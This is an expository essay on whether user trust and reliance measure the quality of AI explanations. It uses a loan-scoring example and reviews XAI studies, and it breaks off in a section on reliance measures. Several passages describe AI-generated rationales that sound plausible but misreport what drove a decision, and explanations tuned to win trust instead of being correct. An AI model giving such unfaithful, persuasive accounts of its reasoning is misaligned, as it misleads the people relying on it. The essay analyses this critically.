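# User trust and reliance as measures of how good an AI explanation is

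## Explanations of AI decisions and what their quality can mean

Many AI systems now come with explanations, which are the reasons that a system, or a tool someone applies to it, gives a person for an output. An explanation might cover why a bank's software turned down a loan application or why a diagnostic program marked a scan as suspicious. The field that builds and tests such explanations is called explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, traced the field's revival to evidence that people were leaving AI applications unused, partly because of ethical concerns and partly because they did not trust them. The working assumption was that people who could see a system's reasons would understand it better and therefore trust it.

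That assumption has shaped how researchers score explanations. Some use questionnaires to measure trust, a person's attitude that a system will serve them well in a situation where it could let them down. Others measure reliance, the behaviour of following the system's advice or handing it a task. Still others time how long people spend with an explanation. Whether a high score on any of these measures shows that an explanation is good depends on which of several meanings of "good" is used.

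### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a lender uses a computer system to score loan applications and accepts anyone with 600 points or more. The system takes off 4 points for every £1,000 of debt and 20 for every payment missed in the past year. It adds 5 points for each year at the current address and 2 for every £1,000 of income. A typical applicant scores 640. One applicant scores 580, so the system refuses her.

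| Input | This applicant | Typical applicant | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | £14,000 | £5,000 | −36 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −20 |
| Years at address | 1 | 3 | −10 |
| Income | £31,000 | £28,000 | +6 |

The right-hand column is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a weight for its share in the output. Debt hurt the result most, and income helped a little. The shares are easy to calculate because this system only adds up points. In most machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others, so a separate tool has to estimate the shares. Many such tools use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the parties that contributed to it. The results are post-hoc explanations, which are made after the output and play no part in producing it. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) write in *A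 Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* that a post-hoc method typically builds a simpler model of the relation between inputs and predictions and presents that model to the user.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision. With £5,000 less debt, the applicant would have reached 600 points and got the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form for automated decisions, using the example of someone who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change, without needing to understand how the system works. Ideally the explanation gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but there is usually more than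 one option. Here, a clean payment record or £10,000 more income would also have been enough. The smallest change may not be the most helpful one to mention, since some things are harder to change than others. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) also points out that the advice holds only if the lender's model stays the same until the applicant tries again.

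The lender might instead send a written rationale, perhaps from a language model: "You already owe a large amount for someone on your income, and a recent missed payment suggests that you are finding repayments difficult." This reads better than a table of points, but it is slightly wrong about the system in ways the applicant cannot detect. The system never compares debt with income, and nothing in it represents difficulty with repayments.

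Even a careful explanation of a fixed system depends on choices, such as what to compare each case with. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) used two comparisons to generate counterfactual explanations for a set of refused loans, with the same scoring model each time. When the method compared each applicant with the average applicant, loan size counted against some of them. When it compared them with the values predicted for people with similar details, loan size no longer counted against them, because similar applicants had asked for similar amounts, and income became the main reason for refusal. One applicant's income was $32,568 "less than expected".

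### Three senses of a good explanation

An explanation can be good because it accurately reports what drove the system's output. Researchers call this faithfulness or fidelity. It can also be called correctness, although an explanation can be correct in this sense even if the lender's decision was wrong. A related quality is completeness, which is how much of what drove the output the explanation covers. If the lender's letter mentions only debt, it is correct but incomplete, because it leaves out the reasons for 30 of the 66 points that the applicant lost.

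An explanation can also be good because what it states about the world is true. For example, anyone with repayment records could check the claim that heavily indebted people default more often, without seeing the lender's software. Some researchers think this is the sense that matters. *Explainability in Focus*, a report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly on a 2025 seminar, includes a talk in which Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defines explanations as arguments for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. This is reasonable for a science question, since a student cares more about why the answer holds than about how the machine reached it. A refused borrower, however, wants to know why the lender refused her.

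Lastly, an explanation can be good because it helps someone do something. It might help an applicant get the loan next time or challenge a mistake, or help an employee of the lender spot an application that the system has misjudged.

Each of these can hold without the others. The system might also deduct points for being born in March because of a fluke in its training data, and the lender might answer every refusal with a full list of several thousand weights, including the March deduction. The list would be correct, but it would imply something false about people born in March, and hardly any applicant could use it. Wachter and colleagues make a similar point with astrology. Someone might believe a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn, and the star sign then explains the belief even if the belief is silly.

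Or suppose that the lender rejected the application because of the applicant's postcode, but its letter gives a different reason, that people with heavy debts tend to fall behind on payments. That may well be true, but when the applicant pays off £5,000 and applies again, the lender refuses again because of the postcode.

An explanation with neither kind of truth can still be useful by luck. Suppose a refusal letter lists the applicant's store card as the reason, on the theory that having one is a sign of carelessness. The theory is false, and the system has no input for store cards. But she clears the card's £5,000 balance, which lowers her total debt, and she scores 600 the next time.

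Lending law already handles some of these demands separately. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the credit rules requires a lender's reasons to be correct, meaning that they must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Usefulness has a smaller role. The commentary notes that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and it does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against anyone.

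The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The legal blog datenschutz notizen quotes the court as requiring, in intelligible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a correct but complex formula on its own nor a readable account of a different procedure would therefore be enough. Mondaq reports that the firm must also explain any discrepancy between its actual result and the one it gave the customer.

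### What makes a measure sound

Researchers cannot measure any of these qualities directly. Correctness comes closest, but the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that nobody can directly observe a model's decision process, so researchers use substitutes that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Such a substitute is a proxy measure, which is easy to record and stands in for something that is hard to record.

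Proxies can fail badly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest care needs and used the cost of care as a proxy. But cost also reflects access to care, and Black patients had run up very different costs from white patients with comparable needs. One such model selected a group of patients that was only 18% Black, which is hard to reconcile with the relative health of Black and white Americans. Even excellent predictions of cost could have failed to identify the patients with the greatest needs.

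Social scientists call the attribute they want to measure a construct, and the degree to which a measure captures it construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity comes in degrees and that people have to argue for it from evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) restates two threats to validity that the psychologist Samuel Messick described in the 1990s. A measure may leave out part of the construct, or it may respond to things unrelated to it. A further threat arises once the measure matters to somebody, because that person then has a reason to push the score up.

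These threats suggest three tests for any measure of explanation quality. The measure should rise when quality rises (sensitivity), stay the same when only other things change (selectivity), and continue to do both when someone is trying to raise it (robustness). Suppose the lender sends a trust questionnaire with its refusals. If trust stays level when the lender replaces a false reason with the true one, the questionnaire is not sensitive to correctness. If trust rises when the lender adds a friendly greeting and a nicer typeface, the questionnaire is not selective. A measure can pass for one sense of quality and fail for another, so the tests are meaningful only once the researcher has specified the sense.

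Robustness is the least familiar of the three and perhaps the hardest to satisfy. A measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, a problem usually called Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that Goodhart noticed statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and that Strathern later put the idea in this general form.

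Let G be the real goal, M the score, and ξ the discrepancy between them, so that M = G + ξ. Optimising the score means keeping only the candidates whose M exceeds some bar m, then raising the bar. The average of the real goal among the survivors is E[G | M > m]. The survivors are better if large discrepancies are rare, but if ξ has a heavy tail, so that extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme quality, the survivors are increasingly the candidates with the biggest discrepancies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong form, in which the score keeps rising while the goal gets worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests checking whether M and G are still correlated among the high scorers.

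The lender might score a thousand wordings of the refusal letter by how much applicants trust them. The most trusted letter could be especially soothing rather than especially correct, although more correct letters might well earn more trust in an ordinary sample. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a proxy needs validation under the pressures it will face in use, but adds that not every proxy turns harmful when people optimise it.

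Selectivity is a problem for questionnaires even when nobody is trying to manipulate the scores. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) had 166 people rate explanations from a system that identifies fake product reviews, using six scales that were each meant to measure a different aspect of explanation quality. Each scale was internally consistent, with reliability coefficients between .71 and .88, but scores on the six scales were so closely correlated that statistical analysis could not properly separate them. The researchers kept the scales separate on theoretical grounds and called the differences between them provisional. Participants may have formed a general impression of an explanation and repeated it on every scale.

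### Why trust and reliance became the measures

An influential model of what explanations do has made trust and reliance seem natural things to measure. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) propose that a user starts with some instruction and forms a mental model, or an understanding of how the system works. Explanations refine this mental model, which improves performance with the system and leads to appropriate trust and reliance, so that the user follows the system when it deserves it and holds back when it does not. Each step needs its own measurements, which cover the explanation's merits and the user's satisfaction with it (for which the team built a short rating scale), the mental model, trust and reliance, and performance.

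If a good explanation improves a user's mental model of the AI, and that mental model affects the user's trust and reliance, then researchers can assess the explanation by measuring trust and reliance. This is attractive because eliciting a mental model is laborious, whereas a trust questionnaire takes a few minutes and software can log reliance automatically. Distrust was also part of the reason for explaining AI, so trust looked like the outcome to aim for.

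Reasoning backwards along the chain, from high trust to a good explanation, has two problems. First, the inference requires knowing that nothing else produced the trust, such as a well-known brand or a run of right answers. Second, the chain ends in appropriate trust, but a questionnaire usually measures only the amount of trust. Löfström and colleagues observe that an explanation method could produce high trust and, at the same time, a lower level of appropriate trust. For example, an applicant who fully trusts a lender's faulty system has high trust that is not appropriate.

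Hoffman and colleagues presented the links as hypotheses. The revised version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), calls the diagram "deficient" as a psychological model and keeps it mainly as a guide to what to measure. It also mentions evidence that the links do not always hold. People may feel satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is incomplete or wrong. In an older study of a simulated industrial plant, operators could run the process well with a limited and even incorrect understanding of how it worked. Since good performance there did not show good understanding, it can hardly show that a good explanation produced it.

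### Evaluations with and without people

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) organised the field differently, sorting evaluations by how much they involve people and how realistic they are. They complained that much evaluation rested on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it".

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. It provides the most convincing evidence but is also the most expensive kind of evaluation. For the loan system, a lawyer might use the explanations to look for discrimination in a set of refused applications, and the explanations would be scored by how much the lawyer finds. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that the comparison should include explanations written by people.

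Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people but simplifies the task, so that members of the public can stand in for experts. A researcher might show them two explanations of a refusal and ask which is better. This measures their preference. In forward simulation, people instead see an applicant's details and an explanation and have to predict what the system will decide. The prediction has a right answer, and people can get it wrong however much they like the explanation. A related exercise asks them what would have to change for the decision to go the other way.

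Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property, such as how few inputs an explanation mentions, as a proxy for quality, and involves no human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated the property, or when such experiments would be premature or unethical.

Under this scheme, the best evidence is success at the task, not user ratings. Trust appears mainly as one of several further aims that explanations might help to check. Even a study with real people can therefore measure something irrelevant.

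### The case for asking users, and its limits

There is a good argument that the quality of an explanation cannot be separated from its users. Hoffman and colleagues hold that "being an explanation" is an interaction rather than a property of statements, and that it depends on what the listener knows, needs and wants to do. Miller, drawing on the psychologist Denis Hilton, makes the same point from the grammar of the verb "explain", since someone explains something to someone. Conveying the cause of an event is a separate task from finding it, and is subject to the ordinary rules of conversation, such as being relevant and not telling people more than they need.

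Miller's examples show how much a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows. A faulty seal explains the Challenger shuttle disaster better than the oxygen in the atmosphere does, because everybody takes the oxygen for granted. This is so even though the oxygen was certainly a cause and the seal only a likely one. In one experiment, people explaining why a student called George had assaulted someone at school gave different causes depending on what they thought the listener already knew. Similarly, an applicant who already knows about her missed payment learns little from a letter that mentions only that, and several thousand correct weights explain nothing to her because she cannot read them.

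On this view, evaluating an explanation requires asking users, or at least watching them, and the people who built the system are poor substitutes. Miller warns that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay person. Simone Stumpf, who co-organised the 2025 seminar, complained there that many XAI studies never involve people.

The argument shows that an explanation nobody can use is not a good one, but not that every explanation people can use is good. Miller, following Hilton, holds that a good explanation must be true and also relevant. However, his truth condition also admits facts that the listener merely considers likely. This may make little difference in everyday conversation, where the listener can often check. The refused applicant cannot check, so she cannot tell a correct explanation from one that only seems likely.

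A user can judge an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it seems, whether or not it is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot rate correctness, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. This rules out asking people for ratings of correctness, but not every evaluation that involves people. In forward simulation, for instance, people predict the model's output, and their predictions are scored against its actual output.

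Jacovi and Goldberg also show that an explanation can be useful without being correct. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because they learn to distrust answers that come with silly-looking highlights. Yet none of the highlights show what actually drove the output. A loan officer could do well with such a tool, but a judge would be badly misled if they took its highlights for the real grounds of a prediction about reoffending, the sort of case that worries Jacovi and Goldberg. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), notes that people explain things to teach, to check each other's understanding and to assign blame, but also to justify themselves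 and persuade. If a score records whether the listener was convinced, an explanation that merely persuades can score as well as one that teaches.

How useful an explanation is also differs from how much people like it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this with 189 people who had to pick the best age for hypothetical Americans to start drawing their state pension. During practice, one group received no explanations. Another received placebic explanations, which are phrased as reasons but carry no information, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The third received informative explanations, such as that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to raise the monthly payments. All three groups then took a test without help.

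People who saw the informative explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for those with no explanations. The difference between informative and placebic explanations was statistically significant. The difference between informative explanations and none was just short of significance on this measure, but it was significant for the bonus money that participants earned. The informative and placebic groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent, with ratings within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale.

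People who did well on the test rated their satisfaction with the practice session and the explanatory power of the agent's explanations higher. Shymanski and colleagues found that these ratings followed people's performance more closely than the kind of explanation they received, so a researcher with only the ratings would have learned more about who did well than about which explanations helped.

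## Trust as a measure

Research on trust in AI took much of its vocabulary from older work on automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gave a definition of trust that applies to machines as well, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Under this definition, trust arises only when the person has something to lose.

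Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust requires a risk of loss. A loan officer who relies on a computer's credit scores risks a default whenever a score is wrong, so it makes sense to ask whether she trusts the system. People who label easy sentences for a study, and already know the answers, risk nothing. In Jacovi and colleagues' view, asking them about trust measures neither their trust nor whether the system deserves it. Trust must also be in something specific, which they call a contract. The loan officer might trust the system to predict defaults but not to treat men and women alike. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract.

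Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. One way to check is to imagine making the system worse and ask whether the person's trust would change. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a program with an attractive interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so people who trust attractive programs will often be right. But if the interface causes the trust, people would still trust the program if its predictions became much worse, so their trust is unwarranted even while the predictions are good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

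Trust can be unwarranted without being foolish. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who trusts a system because of forged reports that it performs well. Philosophers would call this trust justified, because the person had evidence, but not well grounded, because the system does not deserve it. Someone who believes a convincing but false explanation may be in the same position.

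Even warranted trust would not show that an explanation is correct. In the word-highlighting system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, the highlights never show what drove an answer. Users' trust in the system would still be warranted, because they would trust it less if its answers got worse.

### Measuring an attitude

Reliance is a behaviour that researchers can observe, while trust is an attitude they have to ask people about. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) say in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* that studies often confuse the two. They compare an experiment by Lai and Tan, who counted how often people followed a machine's judgement on whether hotel reviews were genuine, with one by Cheng and colleagues, who asked people how much they trusted an algorithm for university admissions. Explanations increased what each team called trust in the hotel study and made no difference to it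 in the admissions study, but the results do not conflict, because the hotel study measured reliance.

Trust affects how much people rely on an AI system, but so do their workload, their confidence in their own ability and the risks of the task. Scharowski and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Researchers could therefore be wrong if they infer reliance from a trust questionnaire or trust from a record of people's behavior.

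Another problem is the wording of the questionnaires. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) used seven statements from the trust scale that Hoffman and colleagues wrote for explainable AI. Respondents say how far they agree that the system is reliable, works quickly, would do better than a novice, and so on. None of the seven mentions the explanation, so the score is only indirect evidence of its quality.

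### The argument against trust scores

The case against grading explanations by trust has four premises:

1. Trust responds to things other than the quality of the explanation.
2. Trust often fails to respond when the quality of the explanation changes.
3. A good explanation of a bad system should lower trust.
4. Whoever writes the explanation can raise trust directly, without making the explanation any better.

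If these claims are true, a change in trust alone does not show whether an explanation is good or bad.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. To show that trust responds to things other than the explanation, a researcher has to keep the explanation the same and change something else, such as the interface. This is the test of selectivity. To show that trust doesn't respond to quality, the researcher has to replace a correct explanation with an incorrect one, keep everything else the same, and find little or no change in trust. This is the test of sensitivity. To show that writers can raise trust directly, someone has to raise it on purpose with explanations that are no more correct than before, as researchers have done with deliberately misleading explanations. The premise about bad systems concerns what trust ought to do, so it needs an argument as well as evidence. An experiment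 can show that trust falls when an explanation exposes a flaw, but not that the fall is a good result.

Some evidence suggests that trust can come from something other than the quality of the explanation. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case where an interface made doctors more confident in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a project in Vienna that showed residents their personal carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanation of how the tool calculated the figures, but their trust came largely from believing that researchers, rather than a company, had made it. The project was a case study and did not vary who had made the tool, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. Experiments on users' biases provide a more direct test.

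### When an explanation should lower trust

Grading explanations by how much users trust the system can favor an explanation that hides a flaw over one that reveals it. Suppose a lender's system deducts points from people born in March, and a loan officer trusts the system because she does not know this. A correct explanation would tell her about the deduction, which would give her a reason to expect bad decisions. If she understands the explanation and cares about the decisions, she will trust the system less. An explanation that left out the deduction would not reduce her trust, so it would get the higher grade.

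Jacovi and colleagues argue that the purpose of explanations is to increase trust in systems that deserve it and distrust in systems that do not. Miller (2022) applies this to experiments in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, arguing that a finding that one explanation technique produces more trust than another is meaningless unless the researcher knows how trustworthy the system was.

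In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested such a case by deliberately training a bad image classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photos had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, so the classifier learned to answer "wolf" when there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow.

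The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with explanations and answered again. The explanations came from LIME, a tool introduced in the same paper. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, only 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow. If trust were the measure, the explanations would count as a failure, even though they showed almost every student what was wrong with the classifier.

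The experiment was small and had no control group. Every student saw the photos twice, and a few might have noticed the snow on a second look without any help. The researchers also deliberately chose students who knew that classifiers can pick up irrelevant patterns. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how far trust would fall among ordinary users. But the experiment is still a clear case in which losing trust was the right response, which is enough to support the premise.

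The premise also affects averages. Suppose a method's explanations raise trust by half a point when the system is good and lower it by half a point when the system is bad. If 80% of the systems in a set of studies are good, trust rises by an average of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. If half are good, the average change is zero, and if only 20% are, trust falls by an average of 0.3 points, even though the explanations are equally good in all three cases.

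An explanation that reveals a flaw should lower trust only if the system is worse than the user already believed, as Miller points out. The user also has to recognise that it is a flaw. Jacovi and colleagues say that explanations produce warranted trust when people understand how the system reasons and find that it matches their own idea of sound reasoning. A layperson who can't read medical scans could be shown a terrible reason for a diagnosis without losing any trust in the system.

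A correct explanation of a mistake can be reassuring. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a program that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one because of the fretboard. Its answer was wrong, but it was based on a sensible part of the picture. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right only half the time overall but much more often for some groups of people. An explanation that revealed this pattern would give users grounds to trust the classifier for those groups, so whether a system is bad depends on what someone is trusting it to do.

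A researcher could avoid this difficulty by testing explanations only on systems known to be good, where more trust is usually the right response. It would be better still to use systems of different known quality and check which ones people trust. Ribeiro and colleagues did something like this with two programs that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. One program scored higher on the usual test, with 94.0% accuracy against 88.6%, because it had learned to use clues such as authors' names. On new web pages its accuracy was only 57.3%, against 69.0% for the other. Most of the crowd workers who compared explanations from the two programs picked the one that did better on the new pages. This result is informative because there was a right answer about which program to trust, but it doesn't measure whether an explanation increased trust.

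### Correct, random and missing explanations

A study that uses good systems still depends on the other premises. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*) tested how trust responds to correctness by separately varying a system's accuracy and the correctness of its explanations. Participants first judged on their own whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged them again with the help of a system that labelled each one. One system was 97% accurate, another 76%, and a third, trained on reversed labels, only 3%.

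Some participants saw each tweet with the four words that had most influenced its label highlighted, others saw four random words highlighted, and others saw no highlights. To check that the explanations differed in correctness, the researchers gave the systems only the highlighted words. The most accurate system gave the same label as before 98% of the time with the influential words, compared with 74% with the random words. The table gives the average scores on a 19-item trust questionnaire for the 286 participants with usable data.

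| Accuracy of the system | Influential words | Random words | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Explanations did not raise trust in any of the systems. Accuracy mattered much more, and users trusted every version of a more accurate system at least as much as any version of a less accurate one. They trusted the best system equally with correct and random highlights, and more with no highlights. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a program to reason as they would and are put off when its reasons look strange. If so, even a correct explanation can reduce trust in a good system.

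The middle row is evidence against the strong claim that trust never responds to an explanation's quality. When the system made several mistakes, random highlights lowered trust from 2.6 to 2.2, while correct ones did not lower it. So people can notice a bad explanation under some conditions. But randomly highlighted words are about as obviously bad as an explanation can be. Papenmeier and colleagues left open whether users would also reject explanations that look meaningful but misreport the system, which is the more worrying case.

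The correctness of the highlights affected participants' behaviour but not the trust they reported. With correct highlights, participants switched to the best system's label in 32% of possible cases when the label was right, compared with 19% for random highlights. They also followed it more often when it was wrong, in 36% of possible cases compared with 17%. Participants who saw no highlights reported the most trust, yet they followed wrong labels in only 6% of possible cases. The figures for wrong labels are rough, because the system was so accurate that each participant had only about one chance to follow a mistake. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous.

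### What a correlation across 90 studies can show

Trust is an unreliable guide to how good an explanation is, but explainability and trust do tend to go together. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak by the thresholds they use in the body of the paper. Squaring it gives 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with about 4% of the variation in trust. Results also varied between studies, and Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of that variation was not due to chance.

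The result bears on whether people trust explainable systems more, but a pooled figure cannot show whether they trust better explanations more if it does not separate correct explanations from incorrect ones. A system that gives persuasive but false reasons might count as more explainable than one that gives none, and if people trusted it more, it would raise the correlation. Where the same people rate both a system's explainability and their trust in it, a general liking for the system could produce a correlation even if the explanations had no effect on trust.

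If most of the studies used systems that worked fairly well, both good explanations and flattering ones would produce a positive correlation. Atf and Lewis distinguish "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide, from "trust enforcement", which tries to instil trust by presenting selected information. Their analysis covers both, so a developer who wants more trust could read the correlation as encouragement to do either.

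### Trust, checking and agreement

Two studies from 2026 examined more closely what people who trust a system do with its explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people used an AI fact-checker on eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system gave a verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could open. Depending on the group, it also explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty, or only repeated the verdict and percentage in words. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the verdict or ask for more research, and reported what they had based the decision on.

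The type of explanation made no detectable difference to trust. But people who trusted the system more said they used its explanations more often (r = .26) and the underlying documents less often (r = −.29). These correlations are small, and cause and effect could run in either direction. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Others lost trust after finding that a verdict contradicted the documents.

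Either way, this pattern is a problem for grading explanations by trust. The people who gave the highest trust scores tended to have made the least use of the material that could show whether the system was right. If they trusted the system because they had not checked it, their scores are a poor measure of its explanations. A tool that encouraged people to check more could also receive lower trust scores as a result.

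Gao and colleagues studied 34 people with programming experience, who reviewed proposed changes to Python code with help from a language model. Each participant worked in three conditions. In one, the model only recommended accepting or rejecting the change. In another, it added written reasons. In the third, it also highlighted the relevant code and explained how it related to the recommendation. The recommendation always matched the project maintainers' decision, so it was equally correct in all three conditions.

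Average trust rose from 3.41 out of 5 with a bare recommendation to 3.77 with written reasons and 3.99 with full explanations. Agreement with the recommendation rose from 67% to 89% with written reasons, but was only 77% with full explanations. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two of these differences were statistically significant: full explanations produced more trust than a bare recommendation, and written reasons produced more agreement than a bare recommendation. The study therefore does not establish that full explanations produce less agreement than written reasons.

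Gao and colleagues suggest that more detailed explanations give people more to object to. All the comments that disagreed with the model's reasoning, or expressed uncertainty about it, came from people who saw full explanations. One participant found the argument plausible but noticed that the recommendation contradicted it, and went against the recommendation.

Since every recommendation was correct, the differences in trust cannot have come from differences in accuracy. The study does not show that they came from presentation alone, because the full explanations may have been better. Gao and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations correctly reported what drove the model's recommendations, and they acknowledge that the model may have made up its reasons afterwards. A faulty shuffling procedure also paired some code changes with some conditions more often than others. The study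 did not test whether full explanations would have raised trust just as much when the recommendation was wrong.

### Trust as a goal

Trust still matters, because people tend not to use systems they distrust, and they cannot benefit from a system they do not use. Lee and See call it disuse when people reject automation that could have done the job, and misuse when people rely on automation they should not. They treat both as failures. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) cites studies from the 1990s in which people used the automated systems they trusted and did not use the ones they did not trust. Operators also worked without automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

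People cannot always replace trust with understanding. Lee and See point out that trust guides people's reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for them to understand it fully. A doctor with patients to see cannot investigate how a diagnostic program arrives at every result. If the program is good but the doctor ignores it out of unfounded suspicion, an explanation that removes the suspicion is valuable.

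Measuring trust makes sense when the question is whether people will accept a system. But trust only partly determines adoption, because people sometimes use tools they distrust. Baltes and colleagues note that many software developers have adopted AI assistants despite doubting their accuracy.

The defence also depends on the system being good, which a trust score cannot establish. When people are right to be suspicious of a system, gaining their trust encourages misuse. Even when the system deserves trust, the explanation that wins it may be false. If a developer persuades doctors to use an excellent diagnostic program by giving them invented reasons, patients benefit while the program stays excellent, but the same reasons would keep the doctors using it after a bad update.

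## Reliance as a measure

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can record it directly. Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported more reliance on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only .425, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

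### How researchers record reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's advice. If a loan officer's final decision matches the software's advice on 80 of 100 applications, her agreement rate is 80%. But she might have made most of those decisions without the software. The switching rate accounts for this by measuring how often a person adopts the advice after first deciding differently. If she disagreed with the advice at first on 25 applications and switched to the advised decision on 5 of them, her switching rate is 20%.

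For numerical estimates, researchers can calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| ÷ |advice − initial estimate|

Suppose the loan officer puts a borrower's risk of default at 20%, the software's estimate is 40%, and she settles on 35%. She moved 15 of the 20 percentage points between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

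None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, looked for experiments that objectively measured appropriate reliance, which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. They searched two research databases for work since 2018 and got 729 results, but only 22 papers met this and their other criteria.

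Twenty of the 22 papers used a sequential design, in which people decide on their own, see the advice, and then decide again. Four used a concurrent design, in which people see the case and the advice together, and some used both. A sequential design shows how the advice changed people's decisions, but it also alters the task. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to drop it, and they have already done the work that the advice might have saved them.

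A concurrent design is closer to how a busy loan officer would use the software, but it leaves no record of what she would have decided alone. Comparing her group with one that gets no advice shows only the average effect of the advice. The choice of design may not always matter much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Accuracy did not clearly differ between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it straight away.

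### More reliance, worse decisions

Suppose a user decides 100 yes-or-no cases with help from an AI that is right in 70 of them. The AI's answers come with explanations in one of two styles, A or B.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 63 | 66 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 27 | 6 |
| All answers accepted | 90 | 72 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 3 | 24 |
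| Final decisions that are right | 66 | 90 |

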